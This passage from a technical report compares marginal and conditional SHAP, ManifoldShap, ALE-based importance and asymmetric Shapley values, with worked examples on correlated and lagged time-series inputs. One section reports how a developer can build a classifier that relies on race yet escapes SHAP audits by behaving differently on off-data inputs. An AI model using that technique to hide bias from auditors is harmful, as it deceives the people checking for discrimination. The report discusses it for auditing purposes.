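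Perfect correlation shows how far this can go. Suppose only the rows (1, 1) and (−1, −1) ever occur, equally often, and a model predicts 1 for the first and −1 for the second. Write A for its prediction at (1, −1) and B for its prediction at (−1, 1). No data constrain A or B. At (1, 1), the marginal SHAP values are

φ1 = 1/2 + (A − B)/4 and φ2 = 1/2 − (A − B)/4

The model f = x1 has A = 1 and B = −1, which gives interventional SHAP values of (1, 0) for x1 and x2. The model f = x2 gives (0, 1), and a model with A = 10 and B = 0 gives (3, −2). All three models make the same predictions on every row that can occur, so conditional SHAP gives each input 0.5 in all three.

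A dishonest developer can exploit this freedom. Taufiq and colleagues describe classifiers built by Slack and colleagues (2020) that relied only on a sensitive attribute, such as race, when given realistic inputs. The classifiers behaved differently on the artificial inputs that explanation methods generate, and SHAP gave the attribute no credit.

### Models that differ only off the data

Taufiq and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with two standard normal inputs that had a correlation of 0.85. The first model is f = x1. The second, g, equals f inside a region that holds 99.9% of the cases and adds 5·x2 outside it. Both models are untrained formulas chosen to show what can happen, and both had a mean squared error of 0 on test data.

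At (1, 1), both models predict 1. If the region is the ellipse that holds 99.9% of a normal distribution, marginal SHAP gives (1, 0) for f and about (0.06, 0.94) for g. Conditional SHAP gives roughly (0.57, 0.43) for both.

Taufiq and colleagues explained 500 simulated cases and recorded which input had the larger absolute attribution. They used a general form of interventional SHAP that can account for causal links between inputs and is equivalent to marginal SHAP when there are none. It ranked x1 first in every case for f, but ranked x2 first in more than half the cases for g.

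Conditional SHAP had the opposite weakness. For the plain model f, it ranked x2 first in more than 30% of cases, although f ignores x2. The formula explains this, because it attributes x1 − 0.425·x2 to x1 and 0.425·x2 to x2. The second is larger in magnitude whenever x1 lies between 0 and 0.85·x2, which happens in 32% of cases.

Their proposed compromise, ManifoldShap, draws the missing inputs as interventional SHAP does but discards every combination outside a chosen region. At (1, 1), applying this rule to marginal draws gives about (0.87, 0.13) for both f and g if the region holds 99.9% of the cases. If it holds 95%, the result is about (0.73, 0.27), which is closer to the conditional answer. The attributions no longer depend on the model's behavior far from the data, but the ignored input gets some credit. In the simulation, ManifoldShap ranked x2 first in 4% of cases for f and about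 10% for g. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, which the analyst controls through the size of the region.

Taufiq and colleagues also repeated the attack of Slack and colleagues on two real datasets, one of them COMPAS, which covers 6,172 defendants in Florida. Their classifier used only race on realistic inputs and two invented columns on all others. Interventional SHAP, which is identical to marginal SHAP here, ranked an invented column first more often than race. Conditional SHAP did too, because they had made the invented columns correlate with race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an invented column first.

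That last result comes from a favourable setup, because the classifier changes its behaviour at the border of the same region that ManifoldShap samples from. An auditor facing a real attacker wouldn't know where that border lies.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen and colleagues proposed choosing between marginal and conditional SHAP according to the purpose of the explanation. Marginal SHAP, which is "true to the model", suits the refused loan applicant, while conditional SHAP, which is "true to the data", suits the biologist.

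The second label overstates what conditional SHAP shows. Suppose the true mechanism is y = 3·x1 and x2 is an exact copy of x1, as in the earlier example with the two equally accurate models 3·x1 and 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2. Conditional SHAP gives 1.5 to each input for both models. This has the advantage that the explanation doesn't depend on which model training happened to produce, but it also credits x2, which has no role in the mechanism. The biologist therefore gets a list of genes that carry information about the drug response, including some that only vary along with the genes that affect it.

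Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) criticised both versions in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They objected that redundant inputs change the result of the conditional version. If the opening example gains a third input that copies x2, and the model ignores it too, the attribution of x1 at (1, 1, 1) falls from 0.55 to 0.40 and the other two inputs get 0.30 each. The model and the patient have not changed. Defenders can reply that the analyst should treat such copies as a single player, which restores 0.55 and 0.45. That works for exact copies, but with ten moderately correlated inputs the analyst has to decide which ones to group.

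Critics of marginal SHAP object that it depends on off-support inputs, which lie outside the range of realistic data. Defenders of the causal view reply that the model has a definite output at every input, and that an explanation of the model should include its bad behaviour. This is a fair answer for someone debugging the model, who would want to know about wild predictions at odd inputs, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the model made an ordinary prediction for an ordinary case.

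Kumar and colleagues also pointed out that a single number per input poorly describes a function that isn't a sum of separate effects of each input. In this report's first example, 2·x1 + x1·x2, the number for x1 combines its own effect with half of the interaction. Analysts can compute separate Shapley terms for interactions, but they then have many more numbers to read.

Finally, they doubted that Shapley values give people what they want from an explanation, such as guidance on what to change. If an input has a coefficient of 3 and the loan applicant's value equals the average, marginal SHAP attributes 0 to it, although raising it by one unit would raise his score by 3. Drawing the missing inputs only from accepted applicants might help, because the attributions would then explain the gap between his score and theirs. But to decide what to change, he would learn more by trying different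 inputs in the model than by reading either version of SHAP.

Sarpong and Commey conclude from disputes of this kind that attributions are meaningful only relative to the assumptions behind them, so authors should publish those assumptions, including the value function, alongside the attributions.

### An importance measure based on ALE

Zhu and Apley, writing in December 2025, reject both versions as global measures of importance. Marginal measures extrapolate, and conditional ones can shrink, or deflate, the importance of correlated inputs. They work out the size of the second effect for a linear model with three standard normal inputs, where x1 and x2 correlate and x3 is independent of both. With a correlation of 0.9 and a coefficient of 0.5 for x3, their formulas give the following values for x1 and x2, as root mean squares:

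| Coefficients of x1, x2 | Marginal SHAP | Conditional SHAP | ALE-based importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.63, 0.45 | 1, 0 |
| 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0.24, 0.24 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.06, 1.06 | 1, 1 |

The importance of x3 is 0.5 in every cell, so in the second row conditional SHAP ranks it above two inputs with coefficients twice as large. The third row has no deflation, so the effect depends on the signs of the coefficients as well as on the correlation. Conditional permutation importance, which shuffles an input only among similar cases, multiplies the importance of both correlated inputs by 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, whatever the signs.

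Whether 0.24 is an error depends on what importance should mean. In the second row, the model contains x1 − x2, which has a standard deviation of only 0.45 in the data because the two inputs nearly cancel, while the term 0.5·x3 has a standard deviation of 0.5. Ranking x3 first is therefore defensible if importance describes what makes predictions vary across real cases. Zhu and Apley prefer the coefficient as the standard, because somebody may later control x1 and x2 separately and break the correlation. They add that the choice could depend on the application.

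Their alternative starts from the same small prediction changes as an ALE plot, but joins one change from each interval into a chain instead of averaging the changes within each interval. Each chain forms a curve, and they define importance as the variance of the resulting bundle of curves. The curves coincide where the model is additive and spread apart where the input interacts with others, which raises the importance.

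The result depends on which changes go into the same chain. One version joins changes by size, smallest with smallest and largest with largest. A second uses a tree to join changes from rows with similar values of the other inputs. The first version counts roughness in a fitted forest as interaction. In one simulation, it gave an irrelevant input an importance of 0.213, while the second version gave it 0.041.

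That simulation had four inputs and 10,000 rows. By Zhu and Apley's criterion, x1 and x2 should be about equally important, x3 less so and x4 not at all, while x2 and x3 had a correlation of 0.9. All three fitted models had a cross-validated R² of about 0.97:

| Model | Marginal SHAP of x1, x2, x3 | ALE-based importance of x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.31, 1.34, 1.13 | 1.63, 1.63, 1.14 |
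| Boosted trees | 1.30, 1.20, 1.23 | 1.65, 1.56, 1.17 |
| Random forest | 1.28, 1.05, 1.37 | 1.69, 1.65, 1.24 |

The second version of the ALE-based measure ranks the inputs in the expected order for every model. Marginal SHAP does so only for the neural network, and for the forest it ranks x3 first. Zhu and Apley found that the forest also extrapolated much less accurately than the network, which fits their explanation.

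These simulations are good evidence against marginal SHAP as a global ranking for tree models with correlated inputs. They are weaker evidence for the new ALE-based measure, because Zhu and Apley judged correctness by the same standard they had used to build it. They also left out conditional SHAP, which they had rejected on the basis of the linear formulas. They then compared the two measures on real bicycle-hire data, where the true ranking was unknown. Both measures placed the same four of the ten inputs at the top but differed more further down. Whether a day was a holiday ranked fifth in the ALE-based measure and ninth in marginal SHAP.

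They also state that the ALE-based measure finds the right importances as long as the model is accurate on the data. This can't hold for very strong correlation. Let x2 be almost an exact copy of x1, and compare the models 3·x1 and 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 again. Their predictions are nearly identical on the data, but their ALE-based importances are (3, 0) and (1.5, 1.5), the same as for marginal SHAP. ALE depends on the slope in x1 with x2 held fixed, and points along the line x1 = x2 hardly constrain that slope.

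In another simulation, they fitted 100 neural networks to separate samples of 200 points close to such a line, with true importances of 0.29 and 0.30. In the worst run for the ALE-based measure, the estimates were 0.20 and 0.38; in the worst run for marginal SHAP, they were 0.69 and 0.005. The ALE-based measure therefore considerably reduces the error from extrapolation, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity between nearly identical inputs.

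It is also fast, taking up to three seconds per input on a laptop, while marginal SHAP took 12 to 40 minutes with a general-purpose package. (TreeSHAP would narrow that gap for tree models.) But it yields only a global ranking, so it can't replace SHAP for explaining an individual applicant's case.

### TreeSHAP's two modes

TreeSHAP has an interventional mode and a path-dependent mode. The interventional mode computes marginal SHAP. It fills in the missing inputs from a background dataset, runs each completed row through the trees and averages the predictions.

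The path-dependent mode needs no background data because it uses the counts of training rows stored in the trees. At a split on a known input, it follows the branch that matches the input's value. At a split on a missing input, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. This mode is meant to approximate conditional SHAP, but the known inputs affect the weights only through splits higher up in the same tree.

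A small tree shows the consequence. The prediction is 1 when both inputs are positive and 0 otherwise, and the inputs are the same two standard normals with a correlation of 0.9. One tree that computes this splits on x2 first and then on x1. When only x2 = 1 is known, the path-dependent mode follows the positive branch and weights the split on x1 by the rows there, 86% of which have a positive x1. When only x1 = 1 is known, it weights the first split 50 to 50, as if x1 carried no information about x2. At (1, 1), the attributions are 0.11 for x1 and 0.46 for x2.

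A tree that splits on x1 first computes the same function, but the two numbers swap. Path-dependent attributions can therefore depend on the order of the splits, even when that order doesn't affect any prediction. Marginal and conditional SHAP both give 0.29 to each input, as the symmetry of the function suggests. Jullum and colleagues warn that path-dependent SHAP is often a biased estimate of conditional SHAP, sometimes severely so.

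According to Gnasso, recent releases default to the interventional mode. That mode requires background data and the path-dependent mode doesn't, so an analyst who supplied none should check which mode ran. Older published charts may well show path-dependent values.

### Estimating conditional SHAP

Conditional SHAP requires the average prediction given each possible set of known inputs, and the data rarely contain enough matching cases to compute this average directly. shapr, an R package with a Python version, offers two general approaches to estimating it. Most other packages estimate only marginal SHAP.

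The Monte Carlo approach generates plausible values for the missing inputs and averages the model's predictions over them. The simplest option is to sample training rows whose known inputs resemble those of the case being explained. Parametric methods assume the inputs follow a distribution, such as the multivariate normal, and compute the conditional distribution from it. Generative methods train a model, such as a neural network, to produce the missing values.

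The regression approach needs no sampling. The conditional average of f given some inputs is the prediction from those inputs with the lowest mean squared error, so an analyst can estimate it by regressing the model's predictions on only the known inputs. In the opening example, regressing f on x2 gives a slope of 0.9 in a large sample, which is the value needed for the coalition {x2}. An estimated slope of 0.8 would lower the attribution of x2 from 0.45 to 0.40.

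The most accurate variant fits a separate regression for each coalition. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, tried to avoid this repeated fitting by using TabPFN, a neural network that other researchers had pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes a training table as part of its input and predicts new rows without being refitted for each coalition.

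They first tested it on simulated data with eight normally distributed inputs, where they could compute the true SHAP values. The correlation between inputs i and j was ρ to the power |i − j|, with ρ up to 0.9. Eight successive values of a simple autocorrelated series have the same correlation pattern. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. The parametric methods were more accurate still, but they assumed the distribution that had produced the data, and their accuracy fell markedly when Olsen and Christensen generated data from a different one.

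The true attributions are unknown on real data, so Olsen and Christensen measured how closely the estimated coalition values match the model's full predictions, a score that tracks accuracy well in simulations. TabPFN did best on three of five tests. On a dataset of abalone measurements with an average correlation of 0.89, its squared error was 1.1, compared with 8.7 for sampling the missing inputs independently. The gap shows how much the conditional and marginal averages can differ on ordinary data. It is not a criticism of marginal SHAP, which isn't meant to estimate the conditional average.

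On another version of the abalone data, with eight inputs, TabPFN improved on the best earlier method by 3.3% and took 4 minutes instead of about 12 hours, though it ran on a GPU and the earlier method ran on a CPU. On the two datasets whose models were built from trees, tree-based regressions were slightly more accurate. Olsen and Christensen advise matching the regression to the kind of model it imitates.

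The computation is still slow. The largest dataset had 162 cases to explain and 14 inputs, which form 16,384 coalitions. TabPFN took three days, and the best tree-based method took 35 days. With more inputs, an analyst has to sample coalitions rather than evaluate them all. Jullum and colleagues report that improved sampling schemes need 5% to 50% as many coalitions as the standard scheme to reach the same accuracy.

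### Confidence intervals

Estimated attributions contain sampling error, which software for conditional SHAP usually doesn't report. Gnasso (September 2026) derives confidence intervals for a global importance based on conditional SHAP. This importance measures how much each input reduces the squared error in guessing the model's output, averaged over the orders in which the inputs can be added. For f = x1, with a correlation of 0.9 between x1 and x2, the importances are 0.595 for x1 and 0.405 for x2, which add up to the variance of the predictions. According to Gnasso, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) developed confidence intervals for global summaries of marginal SHAP.

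Averaging a limited number of simulated draws adds noise, and squaring the error turns that noise into an upward bias. Gnasso splits the draws into two independent halves, computes the error from each and multiplies the two errors instead of squaring one, so the noise cancels on average. He also estimates the joint distribution of the inputs on one part of the data and computes importances on another, so overfitting doesn't distort the result.

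In 100 simulated datasets of 500 rows, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true importance between 91% and 96% of the time, depending on the input. With 100 repetitions, even 91% is compatible with a true rate of 95%. But the five inputs were independent, and the method assumed the right family of distributions for them. The result is therefore weak evidence about coverage when inputs are strongly correlated and the analyst has to guess the form of their dependence.

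The intervals also describe conditional SHAP importance, which can be nonzero for an input the model does not use. In the example with f = x1, a large enough sample would correctly show that the importance of x2 differs significantly from zero, because x2 carries information about the predictions. The significance test does not prove that the model uses x2, however narrow the interval.

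## What changes when the correlated inputs are past values of a series?

Lagged inputs raise all the problems of ordinary correlated inputs. They also have a known order in time, and neighbouring lags are nearly identical. An early value affects the forecast partly through later values, which are also inputs to the model.

A series with two lags is enough to show the consequences. Suppose each value follows the rule

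x(t) = 1.6·x(t−1) − 0.7·x(t−2) + noise

and the series is stationary, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Its autocorrelation at lag 1 is then 1.6/(1 + 0.7) = 0.941, and at lag 2 it is 1.6·0.941 − 0.7 = 0.806. Suppose too that the fitted model has found the rule exactly:

f = 1.6·lag 1 − 0.7·lag 2

This forecast explains 94% of the variance of the next value. If the last two values were both 1, it predicts 0.9.

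As in the earlier temperature example, overwriting only one lag creates jumps that the series hardly ever makes. When marginal SHAP sets lag 1 to 1 and draws lag 2 from the whole dataset, half of the draws are below 0, so the series appears to rise by more than 1 in a single step. With normally distributed noise, the real series rises that much about once in 560 steps.

Longer windows make this worse, because a value in the middle has neighbours on both sides. In this series, the two values before it and the two after it determine it to within a standard deviation of 0.12. Moving such a value by 1 while holding its neighbours fixed creates a spike more than eight times that standard deviation.

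### Splitting a forecast of 0.9 between two lags

The two value functions assign these values to the coalitions when both lags are 1:

| Known inputs | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| lag 1 | 1.6 | 0.941 |
| lag 2 | −0.7 | 0.806 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the marginal column, the missing lag averages 0, so only the known lag's term remains. In the conditional column, the missing lag averages 0.941, so knowing only lag 1 gives 1.6 − 0.7·0.941 = 0.941, and knowing only lag 2 gives 1.6·0.941 − 0.7 = 0.806. These equal the autocorrelations at lags 1 and 2, because the best forecast from a single past value is that value times the autocorrelation at its lag.

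Marginal SHAP gives 1.6 to lag 1 and −0.7 to lag 2 in either order of arrival. For conditional SHAP the order matters. If lag 1 comes first, it gets 0.94 and lag 2 gets 0.9 − 0.94 = −0.04. If lag 2 comes first, it gets 0.81 and lag 1 gets the remaining 0.09. Conditional SHAP averages the two orders, but an analyst can also keep only one of them:

| Method | Lag 1 | Lag 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the partial dependence plot | 1.6 | −0.7 |
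| Marginal SHAP | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Conditional, earlier value first | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Conditional, later value first | 0.94 | −0.04 |

The PDP slopes equal the coefficients because the model is additive, even though the plots average over paths the series would not take.

The PDP and marginal SHAP suit questions in which one lag changes alone. This happens when a sensor gives one wrong reading, or when a statistical office revises an old figure without changing the newer ones. If the office raises lag 2 by 0.1, the forecast falls by 0.07.

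Conditional SHAP is suited to identifying which past values carry information about the forecast. Here both do, and either one alone would provide most of that information.

When the earlier value comes first, the attributions show how the forecast changed as the data came in. Given only lag 2, the expected forecast was 0.81. Lag 1 then turned out to be 1 instead of the expected 0.941, and this difference of 0.059, multiplied by the coefficient of 1.6, added 0.09.

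The reverse order helps to decide how much history a model needs. Lag 2 adds only −0.04 here because its value, 1, is close to what we would expect from lag 1. But a small attribution in one row doesn't mean the model can do without that lag. Over the whole series, the mean squared error of the best forecast rises from 0.058 to 0.114 without lag 2.

### Why lag 2 changes sign

The same forecast can be written as

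f = 0.9·lag 1 + 0.7·(lag 1 − lag 2)

which is nine tenths of the latest value plus seven tenths of the latest change. With lag 1 fixed at 1, a higher lag 2 means that the series has risen less, so the model expects less of a further rise. This is the effect that the −0.7 measures.

When lag 1 is unknown, a high lag 2 suggests that lag 1 was high too. The high lag 2 then lowers the forecast by 0.7 directly and raises it by 1.6·0.941 = 1.51 through lag 1, for a net effect of +0.81. Researchers call the first the direct effect and the second the indirect or mediated effect, with lag 1 as the mediator. *Causal Shapley Values*, by Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), separates the two formally and shows that marginal SHAP can contain only direct effects. *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (2026) similarly contrasts global measures that replace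 one lag while holding all others fixed with those that average over every subset of lags.

Negative and positive attributions for lag 2 can therefore both be correct. The autocorrelation at lag 2 is +0.81, so the −0.7 does not mean that high values are followed by low ones two steps later.

Marginal and conditional SHAP disagree partly because of the choice of inputs. If the analyst gives the model the latest value and the latest change instead of two lags, the forecasts stay the same, but the correlation between the inputs drops from 0.94 to 0.17. Marginal SHAP then gives 0.9 to the value and 0 to the change, and conditional SHAP gives 0.92 and −0.02, so the two nearly agree.

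### Asymmetric Shapley values

The earlier-first rule comes from Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. An ordinary Shapley value gives every order of arrival the same weight. Their version lets the analyst choose the weights:

φ(j) = Σ w(π) · [v(inputs up to and including j) − v(inputs before j)], summed over all orders π

For a time series, Frye and colleagues put all the weight w(π) on chronological order. The weights add up to 1, so the attributions still add up to the prediction, but they no longer satisfy symmetry, the axiom that two inputs get equal credit if they add the same amount to every coalition. Frye and colleagues think symmetry should not be required when one input is known to cause the other. For example, if the later input is an exact copy of the earlier one, an analyst may want to give the earlier one all the credit.

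Chronological order also reduces computation. With 20 lags of one series, only one order is admissible, so the method needs 21 coalition values instead of more than a million. With several series, values from the same moment can go in any order relative to each other, so there are more admissible orders. *Beyond Shapley* (2026) offers faster algorithms for such cases, including one that samples admissible orders at random when the causal graph is too complicated for an exact answer.

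In an additive model such as the linear forecast, the rule changes the values only with a conditional value function. Marginal SHAP gives 1.6 and −0.7 in every order, so reweighting the orders has no effect. Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) also argue in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* that an analyst who accounts for the direction of an effect should account for correlation too. They study genes that affect survival partly through disease state. With two inputs, they find that the gene's asymmetric value takes over the effect of disease state, as in standard mediation analysis. In a simulation with four inputs, the genes were half as important as disease state under symmetric values and twice as important under asymmetric ones.

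Frye and colleagues applied the chronological rule to a recurrent neural network they had trained to recognise epileptic seizures from one second of brain recording, cut into 178 steps. Ordinary SHAP spread the importance over the whole second, while the asymmetric values fell to about a hundredth of their initial size after 25 steps. They also trained a separate classifier on each opening stretch of the recording. Each classifier's accuracy closely matched the running total of the asymmetric values over the same steps, which supports reading each value as the accuracy gained by adding that step to the earlier ones.

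The experiment doesn't show that the first 25 steps matter more to a seizure. Each recording is an arbitrary snapshot, as the paper points out, and a seizure lasts longer than a second. A different stretch of 25 steps would presumably have done as well if the method had added it first. The comparison also changed two things at once, since the ordinary values were marginal and the asymmetric ones were conditional.

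#### Interactions favour the later value

Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, found that the rule can produce the opposite of what its users want. If the target is x1·x2 and the inputs are independent standard normal variables, knowing x1 alone doesn't change the expected target. If x1 comes first, it therefore gets no credit and x2 gets all of it, although both inputs play the same role in the product.

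Their second example is closer to a series. The later input is x2 = x1 + 2·y, where y is independent noise, and the target is (x1 + x2)². When variance is attributed to the earlier input first, x1 accounts for a quarter of the target's variance and x2 for three quarters. An equal split would seem natural, because x1 and y contribute equally to the sum being squared.

This happens because an interaction appears only when the second of its inputs arrives, and the rule credits the interaction to that input. Kelen and colleagues conclude that asymmetric values are not always reliable for finding root causes. They recommend additive models, for which they prove that the rule behaves well under certain conditions. The problem doesn't affect the 0.81 from the linear forecast above, which is additive, but it would affect a model that raises an alarm only after two high readings in a row.

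### The values before the window

If something raises x(t−2) by 1 and leaves earlier values unchanged, x(t−1) rises by 1.6 and x(t) rises by 1.6·1.6 − 0.7 = 1.86. This is more than twice the time-ordered attribution of 0.81, so the attribution does not measure the effect of changing the series two steps ago.

The gap comes from lag 3. In this series, a high lag 2 usually follows a high lag 3, and a high lag 3 lowers lag 1 through the −0.7 in the rule. Among cases with lag 2 at 1, lag 3 averages 0.941 and lowers lag 1 by 0.66, so lag 1 averages 0.94 instead of 1.6. Lag 3 influences both inputs, but the explanation leaves it out because the model doesn't use it. Heskes and colleagues criticise asymmetric conditional values for this weakness. If a hidden common cause produces the correlation between two inputs, the method still credits one of them with the hidden cause's influence.

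One remedy is to include lags 3 and 4 in the explanation, although the model gives them no weight. Admitting the oldest value first then yields these attributions for two histories that end in the same two values:

| Last four values, oldest first | Lags 4 and 3 together | Lag 2 | Lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.86 | −0.96 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.16 |

In the first history, an unusual shock of 1 arrived two steps ago. The rule alone would then have taken the series to 1.6, but a second shock of −0.6 brought it to 1. In the second history, the series was already high, and each of the last two steps brought a shock of only 0.1. The model forecasts 0.9 in both cases. None of the two-lag methods can distinguish the histories, because the inputs do not show when a shock occurred, and no way of dividing 0.9 between them can recover that date.

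### The July 2026 study

A preprint from July 2026, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026), makes the distinction between direct and mediated effects into a test. It judges explanations by two conditions:

- On-manifold evaluation: two models that agree on every input that can occur must receive the same attributions.
- Conditional separation: an input must receive zero if it carries no further information about the forecast once the other inputs are known.

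According to the study, an explanation that meets both conditions would recover the right graph, with an arrow to the forecast from each input that directly affects it. Its general claim is that no method based on marginal averages or gradients meets both.

There are two scenarios, each with two lags. In the first, lag 1 equals δ·lag 2 plus independent noise. In the second, lag 1 equals δ·lag 2 exactly. The three models are

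f1 = β·lag 1

f2 = β·lag 1 + γ·lag 2

f3 = β·lag 1 + γ·(lag 1 − δ·lag 2)

In the first scenario, lag 2 affects f1 only through lag 1, but it also affects f2 directly. f3 belongs to the second scenario, where the bracketed term is always zero, so f3 and f1 make the same forecast for every input that can occur. By the study's standard, the correct score for lag 2 is therefore zero for f1 and f3, and above zero for f2.

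It tested four methods of the SHAP type or similar to it, three of which other researchers had designed for time series, and four gradient methods. Temporal integrated gradients is a variant of integrated gradients for sequences, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly perturbed copies of the input. The scores for lag 2, averaged over the data, were:

| Method | f1 (should be 0) | f2 (should be above 0) | f3 (should be 0) | Counted as wrong |
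|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 | f3 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 | f3 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 | f1, f3 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 | f1, f3 |
| Saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | f3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | f3 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 | f3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | f3 |

All eight methods fail at least once, but most of the failures don't support the study's main argument.

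#### The mediated case

The model f1 tests the argument that these methods mistake mediated effects for direct ones. KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and all four gradient methods pass the test, and only ShapTime clearly fails. TS-MULE's value of 0.01 is counted as an error, but without any estimate of sampling noise.

This result contradicts the study's first theorem, under which both marginal and conditional SHAP give lag 2 a nonzero value in the mediated case. The theorem holds for conditional SHAP, which gives lag 2 half of β·δ·lag 2, but not for marginal SHAP. In a linear model, a feature's marginal value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and lag 2's coefficient in f1 is zero, so KernelSHAP's score of 0.00 is correct.

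The scores for f2 and f3 also fit this formula. The saliency scores of 0.50 and 0.25 equal the absolute values of lag 2's coefficients in f2 and f3, which implies that γ and δ both had an absolute value of 0.5. If lag 2 is standard normal, its mean absolute value is 0.8, so the mean absolute marginal SHAP value should be 0.40 for f2 and 0.20 for f3. KernelSHAP gave 0.42 and 0.20.

A longer proof in the appendix uses a different quantity, the average forecast given only lag 2. For a suitable γ, this quantity is equally large for f1 and f2, so it can't distinguish them. But it is only one of the terms in conditional SHAP and doesn't appear in marginal SHAP. With δ at 0.5 and the same γ, conditional SHAP gives lag 2 an average score 2.7 times as large for f2 as for f1.

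#### The model that differs off the data

The other failures concern f3, and whether they count as failures depends on what the explanation is for. When f3 is expanded, lag 2 has a coefficient of −γ·δ. If a faulty sensor reads one unit too high at lag 2 but is right at lag 1, f3's forecast changes by a quarter of a unit and f1's does not change. KernelSHAP and the gradient methods capture this difference accurately. They fail only because the first condition treats a model's behaviour outside the data distribution as irrelevant, which is the conditional side's position in the general dispute over value functions. A defender of marginal SHAP would reject that condition, and the experiment gives no independent reason to accept it.

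However, training could plausibly produce a model like f3, because when lag 1 is exactly half of lag 2, the data can't determine the two coefficients separately. A linear model trained by gradient descent from zero weights would end up with 0.4·β on lag 2 and 0.2·β on lag 1, putting more weight on the lag that f1 ignores. An analyst who wants to learn about the series rather than the fitted formula has good reason to distrust a marginal attribution here.

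#### Two redundant lags

In the second scenario, the second condition requires both lags to have a score of zero. Lag 2 carries no further information once lag 1 is known, and because lag 1 is an exact multiple of lag 2, lag 1 carries no further information once lag 2 is known. The study nevertheless includes an arrow from lag 1 to the forecast, which contradicts its own definition.

With both scores at zero, no input would get credit for a forecast that varies from case to case. No version of SHAP can produce this result, because its attributions must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average. Conditional SHAP gives each lag half the forecast for both f1 and f3, which meets the first condition but breaks the second. When lags are exact copies of each other, a method can't both make its attributions add up to the prediction and give zero to redundant inputs.

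The study considers FIT, WinIT and Dynamask more promising. These methods replace an observation with a plausible alternative. All three gave lag 2 a score of 0.00 for f1 and f3. For f2, where lag 2 has a direct effect, FIT and WinIT also gave 0.00 and Dynamask gave 0.01. The study counts Dynamask's 0.01 as a success, although it counted the same score from TS-MULE as a failure for f1. A method that always gave a score of zero would have been right for two of the three models. The published scores cover only lag 2, so they don't show whether these methods credit lag 1 in the second scenario. The study acknowledges that the three methods are only partially reliable and leaves building one that meets both conditions as an open problem.

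#### Should a mediated effect count?

Six years earlier, Heskes and colleagues analysed almost the same case as f1, a linear model that ignores the earlier of two linked inputs, and reached the opposite judgement. They consider marginal SHAP defective because it gives the earlier input zero. In their example, season affects temperature and temperature affects bicycle hire. The model predicted 6,117 hires for a day in October 2012 and 6,241 for a day in December 2012, both at about 13 degrees. Marginal SHAP gave nearly the same explanation for both days, although 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric Shapley values gave most of the credit to season, and causal Shapley values divided it between season and temperature. Jullum and colleagues repeated the comparison on bicycle-hire data with their own software and found that the asymmetric values for temperature were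 close to zero.

The July study considers it an error to credit an input that affects the forecast only through other inputs, while Heskes and colleagues consider it an error not to. Zero credit is correct if the explanation is meant to show which numbers the formula uses. If it is meant to show where a high forecast came from, giving the earlier value no credit leaves out part of the answer. An analyst should therefore decide whether to include these mediated effects before choosing a method.

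### When does a lag attribution show a delay in the world?

Readers of a lag chart often want to know how long a cause takes to act. Suppose a factory's cooling system draws power five minutes after the temperature rises, and a model that receives the temperature four, five and six minutes ago has correctly learned to use only the value at lag 5. Let each minute's temperature be 0.9 times the previous one plus noise, in standardised units, and let all three lags equal 1. If the power forecast is equal to lag 5, the attributions are:

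| Method | Lag 4 | Lag 5 | Lag 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Conditional, earlier value first | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Conditional SHAP hardly distinguishes the true delay from its neighbours. The earlier-first rule puts the peak at lag 6 because the window begins there. If the analyst extends the window to lag 10, the peak moves there, with an attribution of 0.59, and lag 6 falls to 0.09. Every lag shorter than five minutes still gets zero, so the delay remains partly visible, but the position of the highest bar reflects the length of the window rather than the delay.

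Marginal SHAP finds the delay only because the model put all its weight on lag 5, which training doesn't guarantee. If the temperature moved as smoothly as the series with coefficients 1.6 and −0.7, a model could leave out lag 5 and reconstruct 98.6% of lag 5's variance from lags 3, 4, 6 and 7. Marginal SHAP would then describe the model correctly but give the wrong delays. Refitting the model can also change how SHAP ranks such lags. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), which summarises SHAP by lag over 13 training runs, expressly does not claim a unique explanation for its correlated inputs.

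The problem disappears if successive values of the cause are close to independent, for example when an experimenter randomizes a dose or price each day. The three rules then give the same attributions in an additive model. A peak at lag 5 is then good evidence of a five-step delay if the model is also accurate, the window is long enough and no hidden variable drives both cause and outcome.

Tests with a known answer show that SHAP-type methods can roughly locate a delay. *TempShap* (2026) used synthetic data in which one input mattered only at lags 8 to 11 (centre 9.5) and another only at lags 16 to 19 (centre 17.5). Across three estimators, the average lag of the attributions was 9.3 to 9.7 for the first input and 16.8 to 17.0 for the second. However, the average can hide errors, because credit spread equally to both sides leaves it unchanged. In the cooling example, conditional SHAP has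 an average lag of exactly 5, although it gives nearly two thirds of the credit to the wrong lags.

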